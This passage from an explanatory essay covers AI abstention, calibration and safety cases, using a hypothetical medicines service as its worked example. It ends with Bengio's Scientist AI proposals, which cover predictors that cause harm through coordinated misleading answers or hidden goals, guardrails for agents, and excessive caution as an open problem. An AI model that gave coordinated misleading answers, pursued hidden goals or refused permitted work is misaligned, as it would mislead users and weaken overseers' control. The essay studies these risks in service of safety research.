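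For free text, a system can check whether a question is answerable before it applies the confidence filter, and ask the user for any missing detail. The calibration set should also include unanswerable questions, with every direct answer to them marked as an error. Otherwise the certified error rate excludes these mistakes.

### A lower average with more errors for some

Raising a confidence threshold can reduce the average error rate while increasing it for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues explain this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) using the margin, which is the confidence score with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. If a group has more answers with large negative margins than large positive ones, the threshold removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

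The table shows a hypothetical case. The margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for the common questions and at −0.25 for the rare ones. The system answers only when its confidence score is at least 1.

| | Questions | Wrong if it answers all | Answered with the filter | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 143 (16%) | 471 | 21 (4%) |
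| Rare | 100 | 60 (60%) | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 203 (20%) | 505 | 44 (9%) |

The average error rate falls by more than half, but users who ask rare questions now get a larger share of wrong answers, all with high confidence scores.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, using five sets of images and text where models learn a misleading shortcut. For example, a model may learn to recognise fluid around the lung from the tube that doctors use to drain it, and then miss the fluid in untreated patients. On photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, every group improved. When the system answered for only half the pairs, the worst group's error rate fell from 35% to 25%, while the next-worst group's fell from 23% to 5%. Monte Carlo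 dropout, which averages predictions over samples of the weights, gave similar results.

The sentence-pair model was BERT, and there is less direct evidence on current language models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that the reliability of 15 recent models varied systematically between areas of law. A filter can widen gaps when reliability varies in this way, but the study did not test abstention.

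To remedy this, Jones and colleagues evened out accuracy across groups before adding a filter. They trained the model with group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. Group DRO requires group labels during training. A team without these labels can still label a test set by topic, language or type of user, and set a stricter threshold or send questions to a person wherever the error rate is too high.

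### Many claims under one score

A reply with ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right. A single score for the whole reply can't show which claim is wrong. If the claims come from retrieved documents, agreement between sampled replies is weaker evidence that they are right, because every sample may repeat the same misreading of the same page.

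HalluHard's three-turn conversations start from 950 questions. Fan and colleagues told the models to cite sources. They then split the replies into claims and had an automated judge check the claims against the full text of the cited works. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, except for coding, where it gives the percentage of replies with an invented package or function.

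| | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| The same with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| The same with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

Search helped greatly with research and medicine, but with it Opus did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. The earlier finding that many claims cite a real source that doesn't support them also holds for GPT-5.2. On research questions, search cut its rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its answers are required not to change over time. Checking only that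 the paper exists would not have caught this error.

Depending on the model and subject, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply also appeared later in the conversation. A filter that scores each reply separately may count this repetition as consistency.

Manrique and colleagues found a similar weakness in models without search. The best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions about Colombian law correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness in free-text answers. Only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct, and models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct. A threshold tested on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of how safe written answers are.

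One remedy is to check each claim against evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) have a language model split a scientific claim into conditions and mark the critical ones. A second model estimates whether each evidence sentence supports or contradicts each condition. The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them, and otherwise reports that there is not enough information. It can also abstain when its confidence is low.

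The confidence score in this design is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition, so it can be high even when another critical condition has no support. For yes-or-no questions, the system also answers "yes" if the evidence supports one critical condition and contradicts none. With two critical conditions that have gaps of 0.95 and 0.05, it could answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.95. Using the smallest gap would be safer when every condition has to hold.

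### Tests before release and signals afterwards

Before release, a team should:

- Have people mark a random sample of the highest-scoring answers, and check whether a model from another developer gives the same wrong ones.
- Measure selective risk, at the threshold it intends to use, on at least one source of questions that played no part in training or calibration.
- Include questions with false premises, missing facts and no right option, along with real but obscure subjects, and count direct answers to unanswerable questions as errors.
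- Report coverage and selective risk for each important group, with an upper confidence limit for each.
- Test in the format that users will see. For long replies, check each claim against the full text of its source, including claims in later turns.

After release, it should watch for:

- Changes in coverage, in the mix of answers or in the topics of questions, both overall and within groups.
- Errors in a regular random sample of the answers shown to users. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 will contain eight or more errors only about 1% of the time, so that many should trigger an investigation.
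- Complaints and corrections that concern high-scoring answers, especially several about the same fact, which suggest a shared mistake.
- Any change to the model, the prompt, the search tool or the documents it retrieves. The team should then repeat the tests and certify the threshold again.

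## The safety case for "I don't know"

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety cases are used in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Engineers in those industries build to a precise specification and look for hazards in advance with tools such as the fault tree, which works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. They divide a broad claim, such as that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe, into claims about components and operating conditions, until test results or a proof can support each one. The argument then mostly stands until the next design change.

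A safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. Five errors in 500 test answers are a reason to expect few errors next month only if next month's questions resemble the test questions, and writing the argument down makes that condition explicit.

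Lee and colleagues explain why this method is hard to apply to language models. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying its abilities beforehand. Testers often have no agreed right answers, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A supplier may also change the model without asking the operator. Abstention eases the first problem a little, because the operator only has to show that few of the model's errors pass the filter, not explain why the model is right.

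### A medicines-information service

A hypothetical public service answers questions about medicines, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular blood-pressure tablet. It receives 10,000 questions a day, and its model would get 88% right if it answered them all. With a confidence threshold, the model answers 60% and the service passes the rest to pharmacists. In a test of 500 answers that passed the threshold, five were wrong, an error rate of 1% with an upper limit of 2.1% at 95% confidence.

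| Per day | Answer everything | Abstain, 1% wrong | Abstain, 2.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,200 | 60 | 126 |
| Questions for pharmacists | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Of those, questions the model would have got wrong | – | 1,140 (28.5%) | 1,074 (26.9%) |

At the 1% rate, the filter removes 95% of the errors but withholds 2,860 correct answers, about 2.5 for every error it prevents. The remaining 60 errors a day add up to about 22,000 a year. Whether that is acceptable can't be calculated from these figures, so the safety case needs a stated limit and a justification for it, such as a comparison with the advice people get now.

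Suppose the operator sets the limit at 2.5%. The case then needs four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2.5% of the answers given are wrong | Marked test answers, with separate tests for doses and interactions | Unfamiliar questions, mistakes shared by model and markers, repeated rewording |
| A declined question reaches someone who can answer it in time | Waiting times, abandoned questions, checks on pharmacists' answers | Surges in demand, nights and weekends, people who won't wait |
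| Abstentions are few enough that people keep using the service | Coverage by topic, return visits, interviews with people who left | Missing records of people who left |
| Errors, hand-offs and abstentions stay within their limits after release | Regular marked samples, new tests after every change | Slow detection, changes by the supplier |

### Errors among the answers given

The test covers questions that people ask once. In practice, someone who gets "I don't know" may reword the question until an answer appears. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of five passes is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. If everyone who got "I don't know" tried five rewordings, about 900 of the 4,000 declined questions would get an answer. Those answers would pass by luck, so we should expect about 28.5% of them to be wrong, the same rate as for declined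 answers in general. That would add about 260 errors to the original 60 and raise the error rate from 1% to 4.6%. If the true rate were already 2.1%, it would exceed the limit once about one in nine of these people kept rewording.

Assuming independence probably overstates the danger, since two wordings of the same question tend to get similar scores. But some people will try more than five times, which increases the danger. The service can treat rewordings as one question and keep the lowest score any of them received. It should make an exception when the user adds a relevant fact, such as the patient's age, because the model may then be able to answer. Testers should also include rewordings, and count a question as wrong if any version gets a wrong answer.

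People may check answers less often once errors become rare, so abstention should be judged by how many errors go uncaught. Suppose people check 30% of answers when the service answers everything, and catch every error they check. They miss 840 of the 1,200 errors. With abstention, they miss at most 60, even if they stop checking altogether. With a weaker filter, the drop in checking could outweigh the benefit of abstention. If abstention only halved the errors to 600, and checking fell from 60% of answers to none, missed errors would rise from 480 to 600.

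A single limit also treats all errors alike. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that wrongly affirming a scientific claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Many questions about medicines have the same imbalance, because telling someone that a dangerous combination is safe is usually worse than warning against a harmless one. The service can therefore set a higher confidence threshold for reassuring answers. Under Chow's rule, a penalty of 99 for false reassurance and 9 for a false warning would give thresholds of 0.99 and 0.90.

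### Who answers instead

Abdaljalil and colleagues assign no penalty to abstaining. That may suit a benchmark, but in this service every abstention makes work for a pharmacist. At six minutes each, 4,000 questions a day take 400 hours, enough work for about 57 pharmacists on seven-hour shifts. If the pharmacists get 2% of these questions wrong, they add 80 errors to the model's 60, so a safety case that counted only the model's errors would leave out the larger share.

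Abstentions also tend to cluster. After a drug recall, thousands of people may ask about something the model has barely seen, and the system should decline to answer. If 5,000 questions a day reach staff who can answer 4,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. The service needs reserve staff or a way to prioritize questions. It should also direct anyone who mentions a suspected overdose straight to emergency help, regardless of the model's confidence score.

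The reason a model abstains affects who can help. If nobody has studied a drug in pregnancy, a pharmacist can't supply the missing result but can explain the options. If the model can't tell which of two similar products the user means, a pharmacist can settle it with one question.

Some people will turn to a worse source instead of waiting. If all 4,000 people in the example did so, total errors would exceed 1,200 only if that source got more than 28.5% of their questions wrong. If half did, the threshold would be 57%, again ignoring the pharmacists' errors. But the declined questions are the hard ones, and different models share many of their errors. Another chatbot that is right on 88% of all questions could easily be wrong on 28.5% of these, and then abstaining would not have protected the people who went to it.

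The abstention studies described earlier can't show how many people leave, because they end when the system declines to answer. Abdaljalil and colleagues, for example, tested their system on the benchmarks SciFact and PubMedQA, without pharmacists or patients. Testing the hand-off claim would require a trial that follows each person until they have an answer and records whether it was right and how long it took. A team could start with volunteers acting out scenarios, as Bean and colleagues did, before involving patients.

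### When people stop asking

A system that abstains too often becomes useless, and its operator may not notice the damage. Suppose each abstention makes a user 10% likely to give up on the service for good. If the system declines 40% of questions, about a third of users will leave within ten questions, compared with about a tenth if it declines 10%.

Suppose that a third of the 10,000 daily questions go to a general assistant that gets 12% of them wrong, which produces 400 wrong answers. The service now has fewer questions to answer, so its own errors fall from 60 to 40. This looks like an improvement in the service's records, but total errors have risen from 60 to 440. That is still better than 1,200, but much worse than the result claimed in the safety case. The operator can discover the other 400 errors only by contacting people who have stopped using the service.

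The obvious remedy is to loosen the threshold. Raising coverage from 60% to 70% would add 1,000 answers. If 5% of those were wrong, the service would give 110 wrong answers out of 7,000, or 1.6%, and save pharmacists 100 hours. The operator would have to certify the new threshold before using it, and might find that the upper limit on the error rate exceeds 2.5%. The operator would then have to choose among hiring more pharmacists, improving the model and covering fewer topics.

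### After release

Lee and colleagues propose that developers update the safety case with results from testing and monitoring, and that regulators or independent assessors check it. A good test of the plan for this service is how quickly it would reveal a failure. Suppose the error rate jumps to 3%, or 180 wrong answers a day. An alarm set at eight errors in a sample of 300 would catch this about two times in three. If pharmacists mark 300 answers every day, the alarm will probably sound within a day or two. If they mark 50 a day, the first full sample takes six days, and the service gives 1,080 wrong answers in that time.

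A change by the supplier is harder to plan for. The operator can ask for a fixed version of the model and run the same test questions every morning to detect unannounced changes. Passing every question to pharmacists until the new version is certified would take 1,000 hours a day, two and a half times what the staff can provide. A realistic plan might keep an older certified model available, or accept only urgent questions for a few days.

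### What a posterior adds to the argument

The evidence for the error limit doesn't depend on where the confidence score comes from. Pharmacists mark 500 accepted answers and count the errors, and that count gives the same upper limit whether the score came from a posterior, a trained selector or a single token's probability.

A posterior can help by raising coverage. Wieczorek and colleagues found a gain of about five percentage points with BEiT-3 large at a 1% limit. The same gain here would spare the pharmacists 500 questions a day. That is 50 hours of work, enough for about seven people, and the saving probably outweighs the extra computation. An ensemble or a trained selector might save as much, so the operator has to compare all three methods on the service's own questions.

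Di Sipio found only modest gains from the Laplace approximation to the posterior, and suggests instead that its main benefit is a principled way to quantify uncertainty. That is a fair reason to study the method, but in a safety case, a principled but untested score is weaker evidence than a crude score backed by a good test.

A posterior would add much more if we could rely on it for questions that nobody can test. No team will ever collect hundreds of marked answers about an interaction that doctors have reported three times, so the safety case needs an argument about how the system reasons. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has made the most ambitious argument of this kind, and Di Sipio traces the idea for the paper to a newspaper interview with him.

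### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a system can limit the risk of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so a vote could go against that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest risk estimate from any member, it can't underestimate the risk.

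Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method weights them by their posterior probability and discards the least plausible. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate of harm is then the highest given by any theory it keeps:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\le\max_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory }i)$$

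Here is an invented example about taking two drugs together.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The drugs do not interact | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| They interact in people with weak kidneys | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| They interact in everyone | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The ordinary posterior average gives a 4.3% probability of harm. With $\alpha=0.1$, the method keeps only the first theory, and the estimate is 0.1%. With $\alpha=0.05$, it also keeps the second, and the estimate is 30%. With $\alpha=0.01$, it keeps all three, and the estimate is 90%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of $\alpha$.

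Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability. The proof does not require the observations to be independent. But nobody knows the true theory's prior probability. If it is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00000005, so the system must consider theories that have almost no support. If the true theory is not among the candidates, its prior is zero and no value of $\alpha$ is small enough.

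In a simulation testing the method, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the run. A guardrail blocked options whose estimated risk of an explosion was too high. With a small $\alpha$, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few options and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail using the posterior average. The simulation had 1,024 equally likely candidate theories, so the guarantee covers only very cautious settings, with $\alpha$ below about 0.001.

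Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold permitted a 10% risk at each step, because over 25 steps that compounds to a 93% risk. Likewise, if the medicines service has a 1% error rate and its errors are independent, a patient who asks 25 questions has a 22% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the problems still to solve. They also describe a difficulty with how people record harm. While the records are accurate, a theory that predicts when harm occurs fits the data as well as one that predicts when somebody records it, but once a record is wrong, the theory about records fits better. A system that learns from pharmacists' marks faces the same problem, since a mistake that every marker makes will look like a right answer.

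### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a complete design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the data, and its inference machine, a neural network, estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories. The prior favours simple theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that is ten bits longer than another must therefore make the data about 1,000 times more probable to have the same posterior probability.

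Averaging over theories matters for safety. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the system estimates a substantial risk of harm, so a guardrail can withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues want a distribution over causal theories, not over a network's weights, so the disappointing results for posteriors over adapters don't refute their proposal. They acknowledge that researchers have tried the necessary methods only on narrow subjects with short theories, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up.

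A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questions the design's safety, arguing that several world models may fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and that people couldn't tell how a very capable system was choosing among them. Another commenter replies that a system trained on its answers alone is much less likely to pursue goals than one trained on the results of its actions. That reply addresses hidden goals, but the objection also matters for abstention. If training finds only one of the models that fit the data, the system won't detect the disagreement that should make it abstain.

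In *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum writer objects that a system can't learn causes without acting or making causal assumptions. For example, patients who take a certain drug may have more heart attacks because the drug causes them, or because doctors prescribe it to people with weak hearts. A commenter replies that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. For medicines, published results of randomised trials also help, since a trial is an action that somebody else has already taken. The objection is strongest for rare drug interactions that no trial has studied, which is also where the safety case most needs an argument in place of test results.

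### What the formal argument covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a formal argument with stated assumptions. The system would record most text as "this source claimed X" and infer whether X is true. This could help when many sources repeat a mistake, because the system could explain the 900 passages with the wrong year for the railway to Tartu as copies of one faulty entry. The paper specifies what this processing step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

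Before it releases an answer, the system estimates the probability $p$ of harm if it answers and if it abstains, and converts both to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It abstains if answering raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. Suppose the risk is 2% with an answer and 1% without one. The difference in log-odds is 0.70, so the system would abstain if the limit were 0.5. For someone who has taken too many tablets, the risk might be 10% with an answer and 30% without one. The difference is then −1.35, and the system answers. Unlike a plain confidence threshold, this rule accounts for the harm of not answering. A medicines service could adopt the idea without the rest of the design, but it would need good estimates of both risks.

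The central theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning ones that would cause serious harm through a coordinated pattern of misleading answers. It limits the probability that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because harmful coordination is rare by chance and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They have not measured either number, so the theorem does not yet give a usable probability for any real system.

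The theorem also addresses a different danger from the one in the medicines service, where a wrong dose would be given in good faith. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from such honest mistakes when they are due to too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, also says the work does not cover one-off honest mistakes, and calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions.

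The published summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes the stronger claim that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The 2026 paper supports a narrower claim, that with enough computation the system would rarely be confident where the exact posterior is not. But the exact posterior can itself be wrong, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the operator of a medicines service would still need someone to check confident answers against a reliable source.
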